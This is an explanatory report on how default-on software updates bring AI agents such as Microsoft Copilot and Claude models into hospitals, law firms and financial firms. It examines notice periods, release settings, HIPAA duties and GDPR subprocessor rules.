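# AI agents that arrive through default software updates in hospitals, law firms and finance

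## How an update can bring an AI agent into regulated work

An AI agent is software that carries out several steps towards a goal, such as editing a set of files or joining a meeting and writing up the minutes. Since 2024, makers of standard workplace software have been adding agents to products that hospitals, law firms and financial firms already use. These agents are often opt-out, meaning that they are on by default and work unless someone turns them off. An opt-in feature stays off until someone turns it on.

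American hospitals, clinics and health insurers must comply with HIPAA, the federal health privacy law; lawyers owe their clients confidentiality; and banks and brokerage firms must follow rules on supervision and record-keeping. Compliance staff in all these places are used to checking a system before anyone works with it. An update can start an agent running before that review begins. Critics of on-by-default agents conclude that updates get ahead of compliance review. Vendors reply that customers cannot sensibly review every change to a modern product, and that most changes do not need it. Much of the dispute is about how vendors deliver updates, whom they tell, and what the law requires of the customer when an update arrives.

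### How cloud software changes after the purchase

A hospital that bought Word on a disc kept that version until its IT department installed another. With Microsoft 365, the subscription service that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, Microsoft updates the software for every customer. Each customer has a tenant, which is its own account and data area. Microsoft says in its change guide for customers that it makes hundreds of changes a year and that running particular versions of a global service for particular tenants is impractical. A customer therefore cannot decline the updates as a whole. The administrator who controls its tenant can only adjust settings within them.

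Microsoft releases new Microsoft 365 features in stages. The team that built a feature tries it first, followed by the rest of the Microsoft 365 division, all Microsoft staff, customers who asked for early delivery, and finally everyone else. Features also reach some users in an organisation before others, as Microsoft (2026) explains in its release notes for Copilot, its family of AI assistants and agents for work, so two receptionists at neighbouring desks can have different software on the same morning.

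A feature's default can change when it moves from preview, its trial stage, to general availability, its full release. CloudScout's *2025 CW 47 Microsoft 365 Message Center changes* (2025) reproduces a notice about a Teams feature that checks messages for malicious links. The feature was off during the trial unless an administrator enabled it. At general availability it was on by default, but any setting an administrator had saved during the trial stayed as it was. The feature therefore stayed off for an administrator who had saved "off" but came on for one who had never saved a setting. Few people would object to a link checker, but the same mechanism can deliver an agent. According to the change guide, most new features are on by default, and a customer has to act only to disable or limit them. There are exceptions, such as Cloud Update, a tool for managing Office versions, which Microsoft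 released off by default.

Administrators learn of all this through the Message center, a feed of notices with numbers beginning MC. In its change guide, Microsoft promises at least 30 days' warning of major updates that require action. The guide's examples of major updates include new services that are on by default and changes to where Microsoft stores data. In April 2026 it became less clear whether the 30-day promise still holds. Microsoft's *What's new in Message center* describes "launch-day announcements instead of early notifications". *Modernizing Change Management for Microsoft 365 Customers* (Barber, 2026), written by a manager on Microsoft's change team, lists 30-day notification posts among the things that a new system replaces, but says the system applies at first only to Copilot. The promise may still hold for everything else, in which case AI features get the shortest warning.

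In exchange, administrators got a way to delay some features. The notice announcing the system, MC1282306, lists three release audiences. Frontier is an opt-in preview. Standard, the default, delivers a feature at general availability. Deferred holds it back for 30 days, which Microsoft (2026) describes as time for "additional security or compliance review". Since the summer of 2026, administrators have been able to put whole groups of staff on Deferred, according to Microsoft's *Enabling group support for M365 Copilot Release preferences experience*.

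Microsoft's *Release options FAQ* says that the delay covers only major features Microsoft has marked as deferrable, that customers cannot pick features one by one, and that a change made at tenant level may reach everybody at once. The 30 days also run from the start of the worldwide rollout, and Office Watch points out that large rollouts can take weeks. If a hospital's test users receive a feature in the third week, the hospital has about a week to test it before other users get it. Microsoft published the notice on 16 April 2026 for a rollout beginning in mid-April, but the new preferences did not take effect for Copilot features until late May.

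The notices have improved for regulated customers by adding a compliance section, which covers changes to data storage, AI's use of customer data and the controls available. But an administrator complained under Barber's post that most notices had become AI-generated text that no longer explained how a change would affect anyone. Barber replied that Microsoft drafts with AI but that people still review every post. This is one customer's complaint, though the administrator has read the notices since the Message center began.

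Notice of an update may not reach the right person. Microsoft lists Compliance administrator among the roles that cannot open the Message center, so a compliance officer in that role needs a separate reader role or a colleague who forwards the notices. Microsoft also says on the same page that it cannot give the exact date on which a change will reach a given organisation.

Microsoft defends defaults mainly by pointing to workload. Its change guide estimates that an IT department that holds back every change could be up to 60 changes behind after a month. Microsoft advises hospitals and financial firms to examine the high-impact changes and let most of the others through. It has an interest in this advice, since the guide also explains that the company needs customers to use new features in order to improve them. In guidance on Windows 365, its cloud desktop service, Microsoft acknowledges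 that rapid, continuous updates can be harder on strictly regulated organisations. Still, the workload is real, and hospitals have few reviewers. The weak point in the advice is that customers rely on Microsoft's labels to identify high-impact changes, and Microsoft describes those labels as predictions that are limited without customers' feedback.

### Assistants and agents

Copilot in Excel can act as a chat assistant or as an agent. If a hospital finance officer asks which departments overspent in March, Copilot acts as a chat assistant, answering in a pane beside the spreadsheet without changing the workbook. If the officer then asks for a forecast based on the same figures, Copilot adds a sheet, writes the formulas and draws a chart. It is now acting as an agent because it has taken several steps and altered the file.

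The officer's job has changed too. Copilot can put a wrong formula directly into a workbook, whereas a wrong answer in a chat pane does no harm until somebody acts on it. Microsoft announced in its release notes for 4 November 2026 that Copilot's replies in Excel would link to the places it had changed. Before then, Copilot could already edit workbooks, but users had to find the changes themselves.

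An agent of this kind usually inherits its user's permissions, so it can open whatever that person can open. Most office workers can open far more than they ever read, including old shared folders, mailing-list archives and files that a colleague once shared too widely. People used to leave these files unopened because they lacked the time or didn't know the files existed. An agent that searches everything in seconds removes that accidental protection, and because it breaks no access rules, the access controls don't flag it.

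Records also become harder to interpret. If a log shows only that Dr Patel's account opened 400 messages at 9.02, someone has to work out whether Dr Patel or the software opened them. Microsoft's November notes also describe a new usage report that lists which agents each user runs, whether or not the user has a paid Copilot licence. This report is not a record of the documents an agent opened.

### Three ways in

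Agents enter regulated work by three routes, and the customer has a different chance to object on each.

On one route, the vendor switches on something new that nobody at the customer asked for, and the customer can only decide whether to turn it off. Microsoft did this when it switched on Claude, a family of AI models made by Anthropic, inside Copilot, and when it brought Copilot to SharePoint, its service for storing and sharing files.

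A vendor can also use an update to expand a feature that the customer has already approved. The name and the contract may stay the same while the software does more. This happened when Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook moved from answering to acting, and it happens when suppliers of hospital record systems add AI features to products long in use. This is probably the easiest kind of change to miss, because the hospital already has an approval on file under the product's name.

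A worker can also add an AI tool without any decision by the employer. The note-taking agent that turned up in an Ontario hospital meeting came in this way, as does most of what people call unapproved or shadow AI. This route can overlap with employer-approved software. Microsoft's usage report has a category for agents that users have created themselves, so a worker can now build an unreviewed agent inside an approved product.

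Copilot summarised confidential emails because a safeguard failed in a feature customers already had, so that fault fits none of the three routes. Agents can reach law firms and banks by all three. A purchasing contract can restrict the vendor, but it does not cover a tool that a member of staff brings in.

### What HIPAA asks when a system changes

HIPAA has no licensing step for software. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which enforces HIPAA, states in *Be aware of misleading marketing claims* that it does not certify any person or product as "HIPAA compliant". Hospitals don't have to certify their own compliance either, according to HHS's *Are we required to “certify” our organization’s compliance with the standards*, but they must evaluate their own security, using either their own staff or outsiders. No official has to approve an agent, or the update that delivers it,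 before a hospital uses it, so the hospital has to organise any review itself.

Under HIPAA, a vendor that handles protected health information (identifiable health data) on a hospital's behalf is a "business associate" and needs a written business associate agreement. Mintz (2016) quotes HHS guidance that this includes cloud providers and any cloud company they hire. The Security Rule, the part of HIPAA's regulations that covers electronic records, requires the hospital to obtain assurances from its vendor and the vendor to obtain them from its subcontractor. eCFR's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* confirms that the hospital need not sign anything with the subcontractor. The company that sells AI software is often not the one that made the model, so a new firm can lawfully join the chain of vendors without the hospital's signature.

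A missing contract can still be costly. JD Supra's *OCR Issues Guidance on HIPAA and Cloud Computing* describes a settlement with an organisation that had no agreement with the cloud provider storing the records of more than 3,000 people. Under the same guidance, a customer must understand the cloud service well enough to analyse its risks, which is harder when the service keeps changing.

The Privacy Rule, HIPAA's rule on who may use and disclose health data, adds the minimum necessary standard. A hospital must make reasonable efforts to limit the information it uses to what the purpose requires, with exceptions, notably for disclosures to other providers for treatment. The Security Rule ties access to this standard, and its access control provision (45 CFR 164.312(a)(1)) allows access to "only those persons or software programs" that have been granted access rights. This wording long predates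 AI agents, and it means that a hospital must check whether the software itself has access rights, as well as which employee was logged in.

HHS has just amended the Privacy Rule. Alder (2026), in *HIPAA Privacy Rule Update*, reported the final rule in November, almost six years after the proposal, and GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services* page on it is dated 3 December. Before publication, Davis Wright Tremaine wrote in *HHS Updates HIPAA Rulemaking Timeframes* (2026) that the rule might add an exception to the minimum necessary standard for disclosures involving health plans in care coordination. Such an exception would do little for an agent reading a hospital's own mail.

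Three provisions of the Security Rule bear directly on updates.

- Risk analysis (164.308(a)(1)) calls for an accurate and thorough assessment of the risks to electronic health information. In its guidance HHS describes this as a continuing process with no fixed frequency; some organisations do it yearly, others every few years. HHS recommends doing it while new technology is still being planned. With an on-by-default feature, the vendor does the planning.
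- Evaluation (164.308(a)(8)) requires a hospital to check its security policies periodically and also "in response to environmental or operational changes" that affect the security of the data. The provision has no exemption for changes that somebody else made. It has no deadline either.
- Audit controls (164.312(b)) are mechanisms that record and examine activity in systems holding health information. HHS's *January 2017 Cyber Newsletter* (2017) explains that audit trails should cover what application processes do as well as what users do. An agent working under a doctor's name needs exactly that distinction.

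Together, these duties cover AI updates well enough, but they don't specify when they must be met. A hospital that evaluates an agent three weeks after it started running may have met the wording of the evaluation standard, even though the agent had been reading patients' data all that time without anyone having considered whether to allow it.

### The Security Rule changes proposed in 2025

HHS proposed a much stricter Security Rule on 6 January 2025 in the Federal Register's *HIPAA Security Rule To Strengthen the Cybersecurity of Electronic Protected Health Information* (2025). The part most relevant to software updates would require hospitals and their vendors to keep a written list of technology assets and a network map covering every system that touches electronic health information, according to Paubox's *HHS pushes final HIPAA Security Rule update to 2027*. They would also have to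 review the risk analysis at least every 12 months. Hospitals would need yearly written verification of their business associates' safeguards, according to McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027*.

None of this is in force. HHS had planned a final rule for May 2026 and now projects July 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that HHS has also moved the rule from "final rule stage" to "long term actions", and suspects that only the less controversial parts will survive. Opposition may be one reason for the delay. Fierce Healthcare's *Feds push back HIPAA security rule overhaul to July 2027* reports nearly 5,000 comments. Makers of hospital record systems were still objecting to the draft in November 2026. The EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) objects that the draft would hold them to "authoritative sources"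 on encryption and passwords without naming any.

An inventory would help a hospital know which systems it has, which it must know before it can evaluate changes to them, and somebody would have to keep each entry correct. The yearly review would help less. A product that changes hundreds of times a year can gain an agent the week after the review and run it for most of a year before the next one, unless the hospital also evaluates changes as it is already required to do.

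### A clinic's inbox, overnight

A hypothetical small clinic uses an email service that includes an AI assistant. A real change to Copilot in Outlook raises similar questions. When the clinic approved the assistant, it could draft a reply to the open message, and the clinic's risk analysis describes it that way. The vendor then updates the assistant overnight, and by morning it can search the whole inbox and use anything there, including test results, referral letters and an argument with an insurer.

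The clinic's contract probably still applies, and if the business associate agreement covers the email service as a whole, it covers the expanded assistant too. The clinic should ask whether the new search sends patients' data to a company that did not receive it before. If it does, the vendor must have an agreement with that company, and the clinic needs to know about it for its own risk analysis.

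The update most clearly triggers the duty of evaluation, because it is an operational change that has affected the security of health information. The clinic's risk analysis still describes the product as it was before the update, so the clinic has to rewrite that entry and decide whether its existing safeguards are enough.

The minimum necessary information depends on what staff use the assistant for. A receptionist who confirms an appointment needs a name and a time. If the assistant reads the patient's biopsy result to draft the confirmation, the clinic has arguably used more information than the task required, even if the result never appears in the draft.

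Access rights are the point most open to dispute. The vendor can argue that the assistant only uses rights the receptionist already had. The clinic can argue that it granted access to a program that read one message at a time, not to one that reads them all. The access standard can be read either way. A careful clinic would turn the search off or record a decision to keep it, and would check that its logs show the assistant's searches separately from the receptionist's.

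The HIPAA Security Rule requires every clinic to name a security official, who is responsible for its security policies and procedures. The vendor's notice, however, goes to the administrator, who in a small practice may be an outside contractor with many other clients. Nothing in HIPAA requires the administrator to pass the notice to the security official, so the clinic has to arrange that itself. The clinic also can't count on a warning under the business associate agreement. That agreement requires the vendor to report security incidents, such as unauthorised access, but a vendor is unlikely to consider a feature that works as designed to be an incident.

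The clinic may get up to 30 days to do all this in the right order if it uses Microsoft 365, has most of its staff on Deferred release and one tester on Standard, and Microsoft has marked the feature as deferrable. Otherwise, the receptionist may be the first to find out about the feature, and the evaluation starts only if the receptionist tells someone.

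## Claude models switched on in Microsoft Copilot

In January 2026, Microsoft switched on Claude by default in Copilot for most of its business customers. Copilot had relied mainly on OpenAI's models, which Microsoft runs itself, but Anthropic processes Claude requests outside Microsoft's cloud. These customers had reason to ask, as the clinic had to, whether an update sent their data to a company that had not received it before. European customers were largely exempt at first, but Microsoft plans to end most of that exemption on 9 December 2026.

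### From opt-in to on by default

Microsoft first offered Claude in Copilot on 24 September 2025. According to Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Use of Anthropic AI Models Creates Concerns for Tenants* (2025), customers could use it in Researcher, an agent that compiles reports, and in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents. An administrator had to opt in and accept Anthropic's commercial terms. Microsoft warned that its customer agreements and its commitments on data location, auditing and compliance did not apply to Claude. Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft to Enable Anthropic Models by Default* quotes this warning and criticises the lack of audit detail when Researcher used Claude. These gaps gave hospitals and banks good reasons to leave Claude off, which was the default.

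On 8 December 2025 Microsoft reversed this for most customers with notice MC1193290. Anthropic became a subprocessor, a company that handles customers' data on their vendor's behalf. Claude would be on by default from 7 January 2026 in most commercial tenants. It would stay off in the EU, the UK and the EFTA countries (Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland), according to the text of the notice in itelio's *Coming Soon*. Government clouds did not get Claude because it was not yet certified under FedRAMP, the US government's security programme for cloud services, according to Microsoft's documentation.

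These exceptions depend on a customer's location and cloud, not its industry, so an American hospital or brokerage firm in the commercial cloud got the same default as a furniture shop.

In January, Claude being "on" mostly meant that it was available. Berry (2026) points out in *Data Risks*, an analyst's brief for Microsoft customers, that users of Researcher had to select Claude themselves and that OpenAI's model remained the default. But Microsoft (2025) also announced, in notice MC1187799, that new Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents would be on by default for Copilot customers with Claude enabled and hidden where an administrator had disabled Claude. The notice included a section for compliance considerations, but Microsoft identified none.

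Microsoft had expected Claude to be available in Researcher everywhere by the end of January, but in March it was still being rolled out to tenants, according to cloudscout.one's *Coming Soon*. An administrator who looked for Claude on 7 January and didn't find it could easily have concluded that the change did not apply to their organisation. Until late April 2026, administrators could switch Claude on or off only for a whole tenant, as Microsoft noted when it added control by user and group. Before then, a hospital could not give Claude to its finance office without also giving it to its wards.

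The notice periods come close to the 30 days that Microsoft's change guide promises.

| Change | Notice public | Takes effect | Days' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| On in most commercial tenants (MC1193290) | 8 December 2025 | 7 January 2026 | 30 |
| On in Excel and PowerPoint for some European tenants (MC1269241) | 3 April 2026 | 4 May 2026 | 31 |
| On in UK tenants that made no choice (MC1546435) | By 10 November 2026 | 9 December 2026 (scheduled) | At least 29 |
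| On in EU and EFTA tenants that made no choice (MC1546438) | By 14 November 2026 | 9 December 2026 (scheduled) | At least 25 |

The table counts notice of the December changes from the earliest dated coverage of each default, so Microsoft may have given the full 30 days. The first notice period ran through Christmas and New Year. Microsoft told administrators that they could opt out straight away, but the writer at Office 365 IT Pros was still waiting for the new switch after the promised date of 8 December. Although a month is plenty of time to change a setting, it is short for a hospital whose privacy committee must first assess a new data processor.

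### What the May default did in Europe

In April 2026 Microsoft gave European tenants a separate setting for Claude in Excel and PowerPoint, with Word to follow. Microsoft announced the setting to administrators in notice MC1269241, which cloudscout.one's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* (2026) dates to 3 April. The setting was on by default and would take effect on 4 May unless administrators changed it. Claude would process data outside the EU Data Boundary, Microsoft's commitment to store and process European customers' data in the EU and EFTA.

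This default went further than January's. Microsoft says the setting lets Copilot use Claude "by default when generating or refining content", so a user might send a spreadsheet to Anthropic without choosing Claude.

Specialists disagree about whether the setting did anything in a tenant whose main Anthropic setting was off. *Microsoft 365 Copilot Anthropic models and compliance impact in the EU*, from the licensing consultancy schneider.im, treats the main setting as a prerequisite, which would mean that the May default changed nothing for most European customers. *Three settings decide whether Claude processes your documents in Copilot*, from the Spanish IT firm Everywan, tends toward the same view without reaching a firm conclusion. It cites a line in Microsoft's documentation stating that Claude is unavailable unless the customer has enabled Anthropic as a subprocessor.

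The notice itself is evidence against schneider.im's reading. itelio's *Anthropic Models for Copilot in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint on by Default* reproduces the text, in which Microsoft tells customers whose main setting is already on that nothing changes for them, and tells everyone else that the Office setting is now on. Microsoft's documentation adds that the Office setting locks once the main setting is on for all or some users. If schneider.im were right, administrators could change the Office setting only while it had no effect, which would be a very odd design. The December notices also describe "Microsoft 365 apps only" as a working option that some tenants have. The May default therefore most likely let Copilot send some European customers' Excel and PowerPoint work to Anthropic, to the extent that Anthropic had capacity, which was a condition in the notice.

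Claude was on by default for European tenants created after 25 March 2026. Microsoft told owners of older tenants to check the Message center for their default, which suggests that it varied, but Everywan points out that Microsoft does not publish which default each older tenant got. The default also appears to have varied the same month for flex routing, a feature that lets Microsoft process Copilot requests outside Europe at busy times. Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Compliance Nightmare?* (2026) describes a notice that listed it as on by default, while a reader with a Dutch tenant had received a notice that listed it as off.

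On 30 April, Microsoft (2026) announced in a later notice, MC1296489, that Claude would be off by default in Europe for people editing Word documents. This notice directs administrators to the main Anthropic setting, so it may not contradict the earlier one. But when Claude came on in Excel and PowerPoint four days later, an administrator who had read only the later notice could reasonably have believed it was off throughout Office.

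### What is due to happen on 9 December

Tenants in the UK, EU and EFTA that have made no choice about Anthropic are scheduled to move to the "All users" setting on 9 December. Tenants with Claude in the Office apps only will move the same day because Microsoft is retiring that option, according to ChangePilot's *Microsoft 365 December 2026 Updates* and erik365.blog's *Microsoft Claude Models Move to EU Data Boundary in 2026* (2026). Microsoft will not change existing choices of "All users", "No users" or "Specific users and groups".

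The December change therefore widens a setting that some customers never chose. Suppose a law firm in Lyon has never opened the Anthropic page in its admin centre, and its April notice showed the Office setting as on. Claude was off throughout the firm in January. It became available in Excel and PowerPoint in May and will spread to Researcher, Copilot Studio and the rest of Copilot on 9 December, all without anyone at the firm making a decision.

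Some customers will lose a limit they set themselves. An administrator may have chosen the Office-only option to keep Claude out of a research agent that reads across the firm's files. That option will no longer be available after 9 December, though the administrator will still be able to limit which people use Claude.

Customers who were content with the old default have a different problem, because the update preserves an "off" setting only if someone saved it, as with the link checker in Teams. An administrator who checked in January, saw that Claude was off and closed the page did not save a choice. Topedia Blog's *Anthropic models in Microsoft Copilot move into the EU Data Boundary* (2026) advises administrators to review the setting before the 9th and notes that they can still turn Claude off afterwards.

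On 5 November, Lamanna (2026), who runs Microsoft's Copilot business, wrote in *Bringing Claude models in Microsoft Copilot into the EU Data Boundary* that the setting was disabled by default in the EU and EFTA, and that organisations without Claude could turn it on at any time. The post was accurate that day, but it could have misled a careful reader because it left out the plan to change the default 34 days later.

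### Where Claude processes the data

Anthropic's contract changed when it became a subprocessor, but Berry wrote in January 2026 that data still went to Anthropic's data centres, mostly on Amazon's and Google's clouds and mainly in the United States. Microsoft recorded this as an exception to its European commitment. Microsoft's *Change log* for the EU Data Boundary shows that the company added Claude to its list of continuing data transfers on 7 January.

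For EU and EFTA customers, the December plan deals with this objection, though perhaps not immediately. Lamanna promises that Claude will process their data inside the boundary by the end of 2026, and existing users won't have to do anything. But Microsoft plans to switch Claude on for customers on 9 December, so some tenants could have it before their processing has moved. A customer that cannot accept a few weeks of processing elsewhere should choose "No users" until Microsoft confirms the move.

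Everywan notes that the boundary excludes customers who have bought Multi-Geo, an option for storing data in several regions, even if they are based in the EU. Even for customers inside the boundary, Microsoft can process Copilot requests in the United States, Canada or Australia at peak times if flex routing is on. A customer that wants all its Copilot processing in Europe has to check both the flex routing setting and the Claude setting.

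British customers get the new default without having their data processed in Europe. The UK is outside the EU Data Boundary, and ChangePilot notes that Microsoft has announced no equivalent commitment for it. *Claude goes on by default for UK Copilot users from 9 December* (Constantin, 2026), citing The Register, reports that Anthropic processes UK customers' data in the United States. Jersey Finance's *Anthropic Comes to Microsoft 365 Copilot* had earlier given the example of a UK legal team working on contracts in Researcher with Claude. The team's administrator would have had to enable Claude at that time, but from 9 December it will be on unless the administrator disables it.

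In its April notice, Microsoft said that for the Office setting, no customer data would be stored outside the boundary and all data would be encrypted in transit. These measures reduce what a thief or a foreign court could obtain later. They don't remove the legal question, because sending personal data to another country for processing counts as a transfer even if nothing is stored there.

### The contract, and what GDPR Article 28 gives a customer

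Under the September 2025 arrangement, a hospital that used Claude had separate contracts with Microsoft and Anthropic. Since January, Microsoft has covered most Claude models in Copilot under its Product Terms, its Data Protection Addendum and its promise to defend customers against certain copyright claims. Lamanna says customers' data does not train foundation models.

For European customers, much of the legal effect comes from Article 28 of the GDPR, the EU data protection law that the UK has kept in its own version. Under Article 28, the hospital is the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. Microsoft is its processor, and Anthropic is a subprocessor working for Microsoft. Microsoft must bind Anthropic to the same data protection obligations it owes the hospital, and it remains fully liable to the hospital if Anthropic fails to meet them. The subprocessor arrangement is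 an improvement because the hospital can pursue the company it already has a contract with.

Article 28 also requires a processor to get the controller's written authorisation before engaging another processor. The authorisation can be specific, naming the company, or general. Large cloud vendors rely on general authorisation, under which they must tell customers about an intended addition or replacement and give them the opportunity to object. Customers who do not object are treated as having accepted the change. An on-by-default subprocessor is therefore compatible with Article 28 if customers have had notice and a chance to refuse.

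The article does not specify what must happen after a customer objects, so that depends on the contract. It gives the customer no veto over the vendor's choice for everyone else, and no right to keep the same service without the new company. Microsoft's switch goes further than the article requires, because it lets a hospital refuse Anthropic and keep Copilot.

A hospital that turns Claude off does lose some features. Berry judged in January that customers who did so lost little except the new Office agents, for which Microsoft had no equivalent. By the end of March, Copilot Cowork also required Anthropic, according to Microsoft's *Copilot Cowork now available in Frontier* (2026). As Microsoft builds more of Copilot on Claude, customers will keep the right to object but will lose more features if they use it.

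### Patients' data and the business associate agreement

A narrower question for American hospitals is whether their business associate agreement with Microsoft covers Claude. Microsoft's documentation on Claude lists the Product Terms, the Data Protection Addendum and the copyright commitment as applying, but does not mention the business associate agreement.

The agreement arguably does extend to Claude, because a subprocessor working under Microsoft's direction looks like the kind of subcontractor that HIPAA lets a vendor add without the hospital's signature. But this holds only if Microsoft has signed its own business associate agreement with Anthropic and counts Claude as part of the service that the hospital's agreement covers. A general promise of data protection does not establish either condition. Hospitals should ask Microsoft to confirm both in writing, and the cautious choice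 is to keep Claude off for anyone who handles patients' records until it does.

Since January, Claude has been on by default. If an American hospital did nothing, its Copilot users could use Claude, possibly before its lawyers had found the answer.

### Claude models that keep data

Microsoft leaves Anthropic's most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, off by default in every region, and the December change does not affect them. Both models require Anthropic itself to store customers' data. Microsoft's contract commitments do not apply to them. Microsoft says Anthropic instead acts as an independent data processor under its own commercial terms and data protection addendum.

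According to Everywan, Anthropic stores most prompts and answers for up to 30 days. If its automatic checks flag a possible breach of its usage policy, it can keep the content for up to two years and the scores from those checks for up to seven. It does not train models on the retained data without the customer's express permission.

A hospital that turned these models on would be back in much the same position as in September 2025, with Anthropic as a direct supplier. Microsoft's business associate agreement almost certainly would not cover these models, so the hospital would need one with Anthropic before entering any patient data. In June 2026, Microsoft limited its own employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention rules (Hale, 2026, *Microsoft limits employee use of Claude Fable 5 over data retention concerns*).

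Anthropic keeps the data to detect misuse, but it may soon have less need to. On 23 November it opened a public beta of a system that looks for sophisticated misuse without retaining customers' data, according to its *Zero data retention with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards is now in beta* (2026). If Microsoft brings that system into Copilot, the main reason for leaving these models off would weaken, and customers could again have to consider a new default.

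### The argument over the default

Microsoft gives three reasons for bringing Claude into Copilot. First, customers can choose between models, which Lamanna considers important because the best model for a task can change. Second, a single set of contract terms replaces the separate agreement with Anthropic. McCann (2025), in *Microsoft 365 Copilot to Enable Anthropic Models by Default*, described this as a significant shift for compliance teams. Third, EU customers will be able to use Claude while keeping their data processing in Europe.

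Microsoft also benefits from offering Claude. *M365 Copilot Adds Choice (and Risk) with Anthropic's Claude* (Berry, 2026) lists less dependence on OpenAI among Microsoft's motives. Customers still benefit, and some critics of how Microsoft has handled Claude like the product. The writer at Office 365 IT Pros complained that Microsoft had rushed the September launch and explained it badly, but still planned to enable Claude because its results in Researcher were better. Everywan warns customers against switching Claude off by reflex, since staff lose useful features and nobody measures the loss.

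The dispute is mostly about who should have to act. One could fairly defend Microsoft's default by arguing that the customer has already approved Copilot, that the same contract covers nearly every model in it, and that adding a model is a technical change, much like adding a server. Many administrators never revisit a setting, so a feature that is off by default may never reach the staff who would use it.

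That case is reasonable for a new model that Microsoft runs itself, but weaker for Claude, because a different company receives the data. Under Article 28, customers must be told about a new processor and may refuse it, and HIPAA requires an agreement at each link in the chain of companies that handle the data. Microsoft took a similar view in January, when the contract changed. It did not carry over the consent of European customers who had opted in under Anthropic's terms, so they had to opt in again. In December, however, it plans to treat customers who don't respond as having agreed.

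Turning Claude on by default is hardest to defend in the UK. Microsoft's documentation implies that the company had left Claude off there because Anthropic processed the data elsewhere. If so, that reason still applies. EU customers are getting European processing along with the new default, but UK customers are getting no similar change in where their data is processed.

Office 365 IT Pros argues that European organisations can no longer assume that any Microsoft change affecting data location will be opt-in, so they now have to read every Message center notice as a possible compliance matter. Everywan advises making one named person responsible for the notices and giving that person an hour a month to review them. In many organisations the obvious candidate is the compliance officer, who may first need access to the notices.

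## Agents in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook

Many employers buy Copilot licences for only some of their staff. Other staff with an eligible Microsoft 365 subscription can use Copilot Chat, which doesn't require the paid licence. A hospital that reviews Copilot for a pilot group of 50 managers may therefore have more Copilot users than it assumes. On 18 November 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced in notice MC1187671 that it would expand Copilot Chat for users without the paid licence. Copilot would read far more of their Outlook data, and an agent would edit their Word, Excel and PowerPoint files. Most of these changes needed no action from an administrator.

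### What each feature could reach

Copilot Chat in Outlook used to work with one email thread at a time, but after the change it could use a person's whole inbox, calendar and meetings. Staff could ask it to find something across their mail, list unfinished tasks or manage their calendar. This was much like the change at the hypothetical clinic, where the assistant began searching the inbox overnight.

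The notice also introduced Agent Mode, which lets Copilot write and edit inside an open file. For people without a licence, Agent Mode could use the web and any files they pointed it to, but not "work data", meaning the emails, chats and files held in the tenant. Separate Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents, which create files from a chat, had the same limits and ran partly on Claude.

| Feature | Could use | Could not use | Administrator's part |
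|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Chat in Outlook, before | One email thread | The rest of the mailbox | None |
| Copilot Chat in Outlook, from January 2026 | Whole inbox, calendar, meetings and "other enterprise data" | No exclusions listed in the notice | None needed, but could restrict it |
| Agent Mode without a paid licence | Web data and referenced files | Work data | None needed, but could restrict it |
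| Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents without a paid licence | Web data and referenced files | Work data | Had to have Claude on |
| Agent Mode with a paid licence | Web data and work data | Files the user has no permission to open | Came with the licence |

The Outlook change had the widest reach and the vaguest description. The notice did not define "other enterprise data". Microsoft promised further documentation closer to the rollout, and directed administrators to it in an update on 20 January 2026, as the change was starting to reach customers. Administrators had nine weeks' warning, about twice what Microsoft promises for major changes, but privacy reviewers had to wait for the most useful detail. The compliance section of the notice covered only the Word, Excel and PowerPoint agents and Anthropic's role in them, and did not mention the inbox.

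The clinic's question about the minimum necessary information remains open even if, as Microsoft can argue, the assistant uses only the access its user already has. Microsoft's *Enterprise data protection* puts Copilot Chat under the same contract terms as email in Exchange and files in SharePoint, but those terms don't resolve the question either.

### From an option to the default

Unlicensed staff at large employers had Agent Mode only briefly. Microsoft reported on 11 March 2026 that Agent Mode was starting to reach Word and Excel. Within a week, Microsoft (2026) announced in notice MC1253858 that unlicensed users in tenants of more than 2,000 people would lose Copilot in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and OneNote on 15 April. Drexel University's *Copilot Chat change in Office Apps* confirms that the removal went ahead. Smaller tenants kept Copilot in Word, Excel and PowerPoint, with usage limits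 that Microsoft (2026) calls "standard access". Directions on Microsoft (2026) noted that only the large tenants could see the removal notice.

Microsoft said it was reserving the full experience for people with a paid licence. It did not change the inbox and calendar access in Outlook. A large hospital that ignored every notice that winter would have gained an editing agent, lost it about five weeks later, and kept an assistant that could search its staff's mail, all for reasons unrelated to any compliance review.

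Licensed users gained Agent Mode in Word in November 2025, in Excel on the web in December and in desktop Excel in January, according to Microsoft. On 22 April 2026, Microsoft's *Copilot's agentic capabilities in Word, Excel, and PowerPoint are generally available* (2026) announced that Agent Mode was now the default for customers with Microsoft 365 Copilot. Licensed users who opened Copilot in Word now got the version that edits, without having to choose it.

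Microsoft said that earlier models could answer questions about a document but often failed when asked to change it, and that newer ones handled multi-step edits more reliably. In the month of usage figures it published, use per person rose by 67% in Excel, 52% in Word and 11% in PowerPoint, and the rate of thumbs-up ratings rose by 65%, 21% and 25% respectively. These are good signs that people liked the agent, but they don't measure whether its formulas were right.

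In the same post, Microsoft said it still wanted to make editing of "finance spreadsheets and legal documents" more reliable, and to make it easier to preview changes and understand the reasons for them. The new default therefore still needed work on the documents that matter most to banks and law firms.

### What the agent does to a file

Suppose a hospital quality manager with a paid licence asks Copilot in Word to shorten a report on patient falls and add a table of ward figures. Copilot reads the open report and any files the manager has referenced. It can also use other work data that the manager has permission to open and, if web search is on, send a short query to Bing. It then edits the report with Word's built-in features, such as headings and tables, and shows what it is doing and why. The manager can redirect it at any point.

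Whether users review Copilot's edits before or after they are applied depends on the application. Microsoft's October 2026 announcement of legal tools, reproduced in Releasebot's *Microsoft Copilot Updates & Release Notes* (2026), says that Copilot in Word shows proposed edits and applies them only once the user agrees. When Copilot redlines a contract, Word records the edits as tracked changes. In Excel, Copilot changes the workbook and the user checks afterwards. Microsoft's finance announcement later that month says Copilot can explain when specific changes were made and by whom, and can reverse one edit without affecting the others.

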